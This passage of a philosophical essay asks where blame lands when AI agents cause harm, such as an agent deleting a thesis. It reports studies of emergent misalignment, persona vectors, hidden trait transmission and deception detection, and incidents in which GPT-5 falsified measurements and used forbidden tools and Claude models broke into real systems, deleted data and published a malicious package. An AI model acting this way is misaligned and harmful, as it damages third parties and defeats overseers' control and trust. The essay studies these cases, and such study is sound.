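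### Whether a model's preferences form a ranking

The best-known attempt to measure models' preferences is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these and asked which state of the world they would prefer, repeating the questions and swapping the order of the options.

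They then gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, chosen so that this formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

$$\text{probability of choosing } A \text{ over } B = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For instance, if $A$ and $B$ have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose $A$ about 84% of the time.

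Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. Preferences are incoherent if they form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

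GPT-4o's choices implied some ugly priorities, such as trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valuing its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A person who seriously held these priorities would deserve disapproval.

One way to resist this conclusion is to deny that the preferences form a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They used a stricter standard than the absence of cycles. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed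 the same. In dilemmas about a runaway car, for example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. They estimate that the effective number of rankings in the car dilemmas was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, and 2.6 for human answers, though the human answers came from many different people.

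This is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it might seem, because the seven models are fairly small and *Utility Engineering* also found small models less coherent. It is also doubtful that the separate rankings are separate sets of values, because the method produced about 4.5 rankings when Qwen 2.5 14B compared the half-lives of isotopes, which doesn't involve values. The model was probably using several rough rules for guessing, and it may do the same when it compares athletes and executives.

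In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found large inconsistencies in six models' numerical judgments about what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. These results show that the models are unreliable at estimating other people's preferences, but not that they have no preferences of their own.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

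The other way to resist is to accept the ranking but deny that it reflects desires. A person can say which of two strangers' football teams she would rather see win without being willing to do anything to help either. On the dispositional theory, a preference that never affects what she does is hardly a desire.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models produce better work when it would bring about outcomes they prefer. They first worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality or adopting a certain policy. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, the researchers told the model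 that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Some of these outcomes ranked high for that model and others ranked low. Panels of three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

If a model wanted the outcomes it ranked highly, it should have written better when one of them was at stake. It didn't. The researchers also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the quality of the writing could change:

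| What distinguished the first prompt from the second | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| The sponsor would fund a high-ranked outcome, not a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| It urged the model to make an effort | 76.8% |
| It called the model "world-class", not "skilled" | 61.2% |
| The sponsor would fund something harmful, with no sponsor in the second prompt | 40.5% |

The first figure could be due to chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than having nothing at stake. Pleas for effort did improve the writing, so the models weren't already doing their best.

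This is strong evidence against reading GPT-4o's exchange rates as a kind of contempt for Americans, although Zhou and Ackerman did not test GPT-4o. But it doesn't show that models want nothing. A conscientious translator also does the same job whichever charity gets the fee, and the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. The last row of the table shows that the models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to refuse, so this could be a weak form of refusal, or it could be the closest thing in the study to a concern that affects conduct.

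Other results are similarly mixed. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but did not reliably predict how well they performed a task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to use preferences that models had expressed beforehand to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, where there is nothing left to plan for. The most consistent mismatch concerned how much money the model itself received. That is unfortunate, because to call an agent selfish, we need to know how much weight it gives to its own gain.

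An interpretationist should attribute whatever desires predict conduct best. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the best predictor would be a desire to do what the prompt asks, because the plea for effort had by far the largest effect. If the agent that deleted the thesis was like this, it resembled an employee who does whatever the boss says and gives no thought to anyone else. We blame such people, but for something closer to servility than malice.

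### Trying, and saying what you are like

Carelessness is another kind of indifference, and to identify it we need to distinguish someone who can't do better from someone who doesn't bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made this distinction into a score:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result the model is capable of} - \text{random result}}$$

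Each term is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, however limited they are, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure the blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement was slightly off. The researchers first asked the models only to estimate a block's height, to see how accurately they could do it. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and a model's towers average 17 cm but would average 18 cm if it measured as well as it could. The model then scores 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random towers.

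Most of the eight models scored below the maximum, largely because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards something else. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting property of the models. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt slightly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance, and telling the model that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

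Everitt and colleagues tested models from early 2025, and current agents are far more persistent. Their method is still useful for thinking about blame, because a low score means that the model was able to do better, so inability is no excuse. But developers may have trained models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that looks lazy could be pursuing another goal. The method also measures only how hard models pursue a goal that somebody has given them, not how much they care about anything else. To measure care for third parties, we could test how well an agent checks for backups when that is its only task, and then whether it checks as well when its task is to free up space.

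Newer evidence suggests that agents pursue goals fairly robustly but can be distracted. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent coped well when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach one goal as a means to another. But irrelevant features that looked like goals could divert it from its task.

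*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks based on real life. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction we would expect from people, when chance alone would give 50%. Models that had been through the later stages of training described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than models trained only on prediction. A model's claim to be considerate therefore shouldn't count as evidence that it is.

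Yet in Smolin and Wilder's study, the best models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions very well. The difference may be that a model can work out a probability from the case in front of it, whereas a questionnaire about its character mostly prompts the sort of answer its developers rewarded.

### Whether a model means to deceive

Lying to someone to take advantage of them is a clear example of ill will, but it is unusually hard to establish in a machine. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind explain why. They adopt a form of interpretationism and point out that deception involves a belief that something is false and the goal of making somebody else believe it.

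Plenty of misleading behaviour involves no attempt to influence what anyone believes. A stick insect fools birds just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may have learned only that whining opens doors. To find out whether the dog is trying to influence what you think, you could look obviously sceptical and see whether it changes its approach. A poker player who bluffs would change approach, because a bluff is meant to affect what the other player believes.

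A language model may also be pretending. In one test, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but also described itself snapping to attention with a calm face and adrenaline in its veins. This reads like fiction, and writing a character who lies is not lying. When Smith and colleagues asked the model to stop role-playing after prompts from this set of tests, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again.

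In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. This time it was very hard to get the model to drop the claim, though this wasn't so when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than dishonest when it called itself Qwen.

When a model says something false, it may be lying, playing a part or making a mistake, and only lying calls for blame. With an animal, we can often rule out some of these explanations because we can assume that it wants food, safety or a mate and infer its beliefs from what it does. We can't be certain of a language model's beliefs or its goals, and the same statement can fit a different guess about its beliefs if we also change our guess about its goals. The usual way to catch liars is to notice that they act on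 beliefs they deny, but if a chatbot only talks, we can only compare its statements with one another.

Agents' beliefs are easier to judge because agents issue commands. If an agent reports that no backup exists while running a command to restore a thesis from one, we have good reason to think it doesn't believe its own report. But an agent can treat a task as fiction, which would affect how we interpret everything it does in that task.

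### How stable an attitude has to be

Smith and colleagues conclude that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals do. That alone doesn't show that models have only responses to prompts and no real attitudes, because people are also less consistent than we like to think. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. Of those told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. Of those told that 400 would die under it, which is the same outcome, only 22% did, yet we don't conclude that the participants had no concern for the patients.

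Concern for others can also vary greatly with circumstances. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late for a talk. Many of the students evidently cared about the man, but not enough to be late for him. Attributing that attitude to them implies that their behaviour will vary with how much time they have.

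Being late is a reason to hurry past someone who needs help, though a poor one. If the students had instead stopped for men on their left and ignored men on their right, we would have suspected a problem with their eyesight before we called them callous. Variation in conduct is evidence against an attitude when nothing the agent could care about explains it. An agent that spares the thesis when the disk is half empty but deletes it when the disk is nearly full may give the owner's work a small but definite weight. It probably has no attitude to that work if its decision depends on whether the folder's name begins with a capital letter.

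An attitude doesn't have to last long for an act to express it. Babila may have taken a dislike to you only that morning, and stepping on your foot would still express it. To blame an agent for a single act, we need an attitude that explains the act and would have stayed the same if somebody had described the situation differently, whereas calling the agent callous in general takes evidence from many situations. The best models' beliefs already meet the first standard in the problems that Smolin and Wilder set, but nobody has shown that a model's concern for other people, or its lack of concern, does.

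Interpretationists will have to decide how much predictive success is "sufficient", and people are the natural comparison. Smolin and Wilder didn't test any people, so we can't say whether a capable model's decisions follow its beliefs more or less closely than a doctor's do.

The comparison with people is least helpful when a prompt changes almost everything at once. A man who is gentle with his children and brutal to his staff has one memory and one name, and we can blame him for his brutality. But a prompt of a few lines can give a model a new name, new aims and apparently new beliefs, and it isn't obvious that what comes before and after the prompt is a single agent with changeable attitudes.

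## Whether the attitude belongs to the model, the conversation or the character

Suppose a company runs two agents on the same weights. It tells the first to free up disk space quickly and not to worry about whose files it deletes. It tells the second to free up space and to be considerate to everyone who uses the computer. Both find a folder with the only copy of a thesis. The first agent deletes it, and the second sends the owner a message and waits for her reply.

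If the deletion showed indifference, something must have been indifferent, and there are at least four candidates:

- the model, meaning the weights that both agents share;
- the instance, meaning the one run that ended in the deletion;
- a persona, meaning a callous character that could turn up again in other instances;
- the wider system, meaning the weights together with the instructions, tools and stored notes.

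### The weights and the wider system

The weights alone can't explain why only one agent deleted the thesis, because both agents have the same weights. But the weights do determine how easily the model can be made to delete it. Here a single line of instructions was enough, whereas another model might refuse until a user had argued with it for an hour. A model that gives way so easily is servile, but with kind instructions it might never harm anyone.

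The wider system is an attractive candidate mainly because it includes everything that made a difference, but it also includes too much. Somebody at the company wrote the line about not worrying whose files they were, and the lack of concern in it belongs to that person. If an order counted as part of the mind of whoever obeyed it, we would have to attribute a sergeant's cruelty to the private who followed his orders.

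A note the agent wrote itself is more plausibly part of the agent than the company's instruction is, because later instances rely on it much as a forgetful person relies on a diary. For example, after several jobs an agent might store the sentence "Owners rarely complain", and later instances might read it and delete files without asking. The same argument doesn't apply to the command line, because it lets the agent delete a folder but gives it no reason to.

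### Chalmers's thread

The philosopher David Chalmers also rejects the weights as a candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his three reasons: a model is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts, as our two agents illustrate.

The hardware is not a better candidate for what holds the attitude. A single conversation may go to a server in New York for one reply and to one in Texas for the next, and one chip can process many conversations at once, so the same chip could be running both of our agents. The remaining candidate is the instance, which isn't tied to any particular machine and which Chalmers calls a virtual instance. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* uses Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart to show that such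 a thing can be real, since the cart also runs on machines around the world and you can still put things in it.

Because a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. He compares threads to the office and home selves in the television series *Severance*, who share a body but live separate mental lives. He sympathises with theories on which psychological continuity, not the body, makes someone the same person over time. On such a theory, our two agents are distinct although they share weights.

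Chalmers doesn't claim that a thread really has beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a "quasi-belief": a system has one if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Chalmers admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs. So his argument shows where an attitude would be if there were one, and a thread that is only quasi-indifferent is hardly a fitting target of blame.

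### What lasts through a conversation

Jonathan Birch thinks that no single individual persists through a conversation with a chatbot. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where you see a different doctor each time. Each new doctor reads the notes but is still a different person, however good the notes are. If he is right, whatever had identified the folder as somebody's thesis no longer existed by the time of the deletion command.

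Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than a transcript connects the steps. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that it reuses when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these connections to earlier tokens (8 in each of 80 layers for each of 100 tokens). Some of these connections seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature standing for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, and this feature steered the line towards that word.

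Birch could point out that when a conversation moves to another server, the service often discards the numbers the model has computed and recomputes them from the transcript. But the same weights applied to the same transcript produce almost exactly the same numbers, including any that represent a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* argues that one doctor taking over from another would be comparable only if the second had the first one's brain and an identical history of experience.

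If a conversation switches models partway through, the new model can't use the numbers the old one computed and has to compute its own. Given the words "His hunger", it might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers would count one thread.

For blame, their view seems better. Suppose one model identifies the folder as somebody's thesis, and the company's software then switches to a second model, which generates the command to delete it. The second model had the sentence about the thesis in its input and could have asked the owner. The first model, had it continued, might have looked for a backup. If the command expressed an attitude, the attitude was the second model's, just as a nurse who reads the notes at the start of a shift and then gives a dangerous dose is responsible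 for giving it.

Congdon suggests that two models could take turns token by token and still produce coherent text. If they deleted the thesis this way, neither would have done it alone, and it might be impossible to say whose attitude the command expressed. This is a good reason not to expect every output to have a single author, but most outputs aren't produced this way.

### When a part becomes a character

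Murray Shanahan takes a more sceptical view in *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), which treats what conversational agents say as a kind of role play. He describes a language model as a simulator that can produce a doctor, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist as the text requires. On this view, the model has played a callous clerk for one set of instructions and a considerate clerk for the other, and it holds neither clerk's attitudes. Shanahan's account differs from Mallory's fictionalism, in which the people reading the output do the pretending.

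We don't think badly of an actor for playing a bully. We would if he bullied the crew between takes, or if he knew somebody had swapped the prop dagger for a real one and used it anyway. The part has become the actor's own character if it guides what he does outside the script, or if he carries on when the harm is real.

The comparison with acting creates a problem for the sceptic. An actor's malice is only part of a role because he has other attitudes offstage, but a simulator is always in some role, and the helpful assistant is one of them. So the sceptic can't say that the callous clerk's attitudes are unreal because the model's real ones are different. They would be unreal only if the model had no attitudes at all, and role play doesn't show that. Besides, an actor who really deletes a stranger's thesis to make his performance convincing is callous, unless he thinks the computer is a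 prop.

Some evidence suggests that models keep something like a self of their own while playing a character. Beckmann and Butlin cite Berczi and Kim (2026), who found that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort character doesn't. They also cite Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that when models played historical figures convincingly, their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish roles, which are shallow, from personas, which are stable, recognisable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that recur.

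Congdon points out that telling a model to act as a villain immediately inverts its apparent beliefs, and infers that the beliefs are predictions about the context, not psychological states. But the inversion may only show that the villain is a role. The callous instruction in our example probably also creates a role. If so, both agents have the same persona, an obedient assistant that has followed two different orders.

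The test for a newly trained trait also works here. If the first agent is callous about files but still warns a user about a dangerous drug dose, it is only playing a part when it deals with files. If it neglects people's interests everywhere, the instruction has brought out a character.

### Bad code and broad malice

The best evidence that training can change a model's character was found by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley was training a model to write insecure code for another experiment when he happened to ask about its alignment, and its output described it as misaligned. He and his colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model produced hostile statements about humanity, recommendations of violence and deceptive advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

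Later papers give different figures for how often models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers. Beckmann and Butlin put it at 50% of evaluation questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% across 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figures are safer to rely on because each is tied to a specified set of questions. Models trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers.

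In another control, which matters more for blame, the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and training on it produced little broad misalignment. Since the code was the same, the model must have been sensitive to what the examples implied about whoever was writing them. People who judge quality of will also distinguish secretly putting a flaw in someone's program, which is malicious, from showing a flaw to students.

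Beckmann and Butlin describe a similar result that is closer to our case. A model trained to answer a coding question with a command that forcibly deletes a folder's contents became malicious in general. For example, it said it would invite Hitler to dinner.

This is what we would expect if training had changed a character, because a trait shows itself in many situations. But a callous person rarely invites Hitler to dinner or declares that resistance is futile, as some of these models do, and that behavior sounds more like a film villain's. So the model may still be playing a part, one that nobody asked for and that it keeps up across situations. If an actor did the same, we would come close to calling the part the actor's own character.

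### Directions for traits

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found a way to measure such traits inside a model. They prompted a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then prompted it not to, and compared its activations. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which applies the method to 53 traits, gives the formula for a persona vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

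Here $D^+$ is the set of replies that show the trait, $D^-$ is the set of replies that don't, and $h(x)$ is the model's average activation at one layer while it produces reply $x$. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers. If they had only two, and malicious replies averaged (3, 1) while ordinary ones averaged (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0), and malice would correspond to an increase in the first number.

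Researchers can then add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it runs, which they call steering. Chen and colleagues found that adding the vector for "evil" made the model malicious and subtracting it suppressed the malice. They also found vectors for sycophancy and for making things up. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that how far training shifted a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model then showed. It also reports that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more evil.

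The direction this method finds also explains malice that nobody requested, so it is not only a direction for *acting* evil on request. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions that existed before the harmful training began. Training normally made 27.7% of answers broadly misaligned, but removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced this to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without this training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

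Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open-weight models. Steering single features made well-behaved models misaligned up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They also investigated where the features come from. Training on human-written documents didn't reliably produce broad misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. Training a model on text about villains apparently affects it less than training it to reply as one.

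Good conduct can also generalize from narrow training. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training a model on only two safety topics, harassment and illegal activity, improved its conduct on other safety topics removed from the training data. Such broad effects are as good a reason to attribute consideration for others to a persona as to attribute malice to one.

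The most direct evidence that desires belong to personas comes from Oscar Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the ordinary assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in the evil persona it was strongly active for phishing. It tracked the preferences of whichever persona was active, with no sign of separate preferences in the underlying model.

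### One character or many

Beckmann and Butlin draw two possible conclusions. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona, so the same mind is present in every conversation where that persona appears.

The difference shows in long conversations. Chalmers uses the name "Aura" for the seemingly conscious being that some users believe has emerged from their chats. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations drifted away from those typical of a helpful assistant during repeated questioning about its own experience. Aura disappeared when they held the activations near the assistant's range.

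In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin let a model take on the persona of Aura, then edited the numbers it had stored for its own past replies. The model called itself a ghost in the machine all ten times it was asked "who are you?" before the edit, and a language model all ten times afterwards.

Suppose our considerate agent drifts in this way during a long job, becomes callous, and deletes the thesis. On the instance-persona view, a new individual deleted it, and the considerate one did nothing wrong. But this new individual would start with the considerate one's memories and plans, and we don't say that people are replaced when their character changes. Phineas Gage became rude and impulsive after an iron rod went through his head, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage", but few philosophers think a second man replaced him.

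Beckmann and Butlin answer that a person, unlike a conversation, has a continuing body. That is fair, but an agent that remembers promising to protect the thesis and then deletes it looks more like someone breaking a promise than like a stranger.

The example for the model-persona view comes from the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an uploaded engineer called Chanda at once and wipe his memory every night. Each copy is recognisably Chanda, although none remembers the others. An obvious drawback of the view is that copies of one mind can believe opposite things at the same time. The view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, since otherwise nobody could say when the same one had returned.

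The evidence for boundaries between characters is thin. Lu and colleagues studied 275 roles in three open-weight models and found that a small number of directions explained most of the variation, 4 in one model and 19 in another. This doesn't mean that there are gaps between characters. Two directions are enough to locate every town on a map, even where the towns run into each other.

People who write to a model in different languages may not be dealing with quite the same assistant character. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the direction of the assistant's vector in English with its direction in other languages, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.713 for languages with little. The vector was also only about half as long in the second group,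 which suggests that the assistant is less distinct from other characters in those languages.

### Other instances, retraining and deletion

The candidates give different answers about who is to blame for the thesis afterwards:

| If the attitude belongs to | Is another instance the same culprit? | Is the retrained model? | Does the culprit survive if the company deletes the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
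| The weights | Yes | Strictly, no | Yes |
| One instance | No | No | No |
| A recurring persona | If the same persona is active | Perhaps, if the persona survives | Yes |
| The wider system | If it has the same instructions and tools | Unclear | Yes |

We can choose different rows for different purposes, because disapproval of an act and a bad opinion of an agent can have different targets. Suppose a cruel man burns down a shed while his identical twin, who is just as cruel, is abroad. We can think equally badly of both men, but only one of them did the act we disapprove of.

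The deletion likewise belongs to the instance that carried it out. Many of the excuses for it do too, because an instance can believe things that others don't, and Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons within a single instance. But if a callous persona explains the deletion, then it is fitting to think badly of any instance in which that persona is active, even one that has never deleted anything, but not of an instance that merely shares the weights.

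The same distinction applies when traits spread between models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made one model misaligned and had it generate lists of numbers. Training another model on the lists could make it misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. We can judge the second model for having the trait, but it did none of what the first model did.

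Retraining should improve our opinion of a model only if it removes the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which further training on harmless data hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original harmful training. A company that retrains its agent after it loses a thesis should therefore test it on full disks that hold other people's files, because good behaviour in ordinary conversation is weak evidence that the trait is gone. If it is gone, the new model is no longer callous, regardless of who deleted the thesis or who designed the change.

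Deleting the conversation doesn't make blame unfitting, any more than a tyrant's death does. But it leaves nobody to question, which matters if blame requires answerability. If the company kept the transcript, it could load it into the same weights, rebuild nearly the same internal states and ask why the agent deleted the folder. On Beckmann and Butlin's account of stored numbers, the reply might come from the culprit as much as any later reply in the original conversation would have. If the company loaded the transcript into a different model, any apology would be on somebody else's behalf.

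### How the law might count

Courts can't wait for philosophers to agree on whether an attitude belongs to the model, the conversation or the character. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and consults several other companies' models. One of the agents involved uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and none of the others admits to having done it.

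Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification of AIs. Thin identification connects an AI's action to a human who can be liable for it. Thick identification picks out the AI agents themselves, as entities with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can give them reasons to behave. They think the law needs both, because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. Similarly, if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, nobody would want a legal system that could hold only Walmart liable.

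They explain thick identification with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna and Anna always gets the punishment, nothing deters Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves nothing, and the law should treat them as a single agent. By this reasoning, whether a penalty for the lost thesis should also fall on another instance depends on whether the two share goals. Penalising the considerate agent merely because it runs on the same weights would make no sense.

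One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Every action would need a digital certificate, and the AI manager could issue limited permissions, for example to inspect files but not delete them. A court would trace a deletion to the A-corp whose certificate authorised it, without asking whether any instance was the same individual as another.

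Arbel and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce coherent agents over time. An AI manager that needs the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue its goals has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and A-corps that choose badly will tend to run out of resources. The law would therefore help create the agents it holds liable, whereas something can be blamed for an attitude only if it already has that attitude.

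The entity that is liable may not be the one that had the attitude. If a manager that cares about people's files gives a careless subagent permission to delete them, and the subagent deletes a thesis, the A-corp owes compensation, but the indifference was the subagent's. If the manager drifts from one persona to another during a long job, the certificate stays valid and the A-corp is still liable.

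## What recorded misconduct and good conduct show about motive

A court can decide who should pay for the lost thesis without knowing why the agent deleted it. Blame depends on the reason, and there are four main possibilities:

- a mistake of fact: the agent took the folder for a duplicate or assumed that a backup existed;
- obedience: the user told it to delete the largest folder, and it followed the order;
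- indifference: it registered that the owner might lose her work and gave this little or no weight;
- ill will: it deleted the thesis so that she would lose it.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of carelessness, recklessness and negligence. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. A driver who sees children on a crossing and speeds up is reckless, and one who misses them because she is looking at her phone is negligent. Recklessness is normally a sign of indifference, because the reckless driver knew about the children and put getting home first. Negligence may come from indifference or from tiredness.

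A single act usually fits several explanations. With a machine, though, we can rerun the same situation many times and change one thing at a time. Suppose the agent wants to free up space, and consider what it would probably do after each of these changes:

| Explanation | The log shows there is no backup | The user forbids touching other people's files | The owner no longer needs the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
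| Mistake of fact | Stops | Stops | Deletes it |
| Obedience | Deletes it | Stops | Deletes it |
| Indifference | Deletes it | Stops only if it also cares about the order | Deletes it |
| Ill will | Deletes it | Looks for another way to hurt her | Loses interest |

If we changed the facts and the orders together and the agent stopped, we couldn't tell whether it had been mistaken or obedient.

Real agents can have mixed motives. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors, and that the goals in its instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was. Obedience therefore explains some of the deception, but it is a less natural explanation for another finding, that GPT-5 broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools.

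### Attacks on the wrong systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's computers. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

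Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, read its users' data and deleted some of it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used the resulting access to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system and later stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, but only after it tried to abandon the task and found that the command for doing so didn't work.

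When Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases in July, the company thought they were mistakes of fact, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", which favours conclusions that let the model carry on, and to "recklessness".

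The researchers replayed the incidents from just before the harmful actions and changed the evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read data but did not alter it. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the figure to zero.

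Opus 4.7 seems to have been mistaken about whether it had permission, though not about whether the company was real. When asked, it said 75% of the time that it was authorised. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. Yet it raised the question of authorisation in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. This looks like negligence, like that of a removal man who empties the wrong house because the name on the door looked right. He would also have stopped if the owner had objected, but he is at fault for not checking.

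Mythos 5's behavior is more worrying. In replays from just before it committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, with or without those signs. A mistake of fact can't explain this, because correcting the mistake should have changed what the model did.

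Mythos 5 stopped taking its original route only when the researchers stated outright that the system was on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. That counts against ill will, since someone who wants to hurt people doesn't look for a harmless target. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment.

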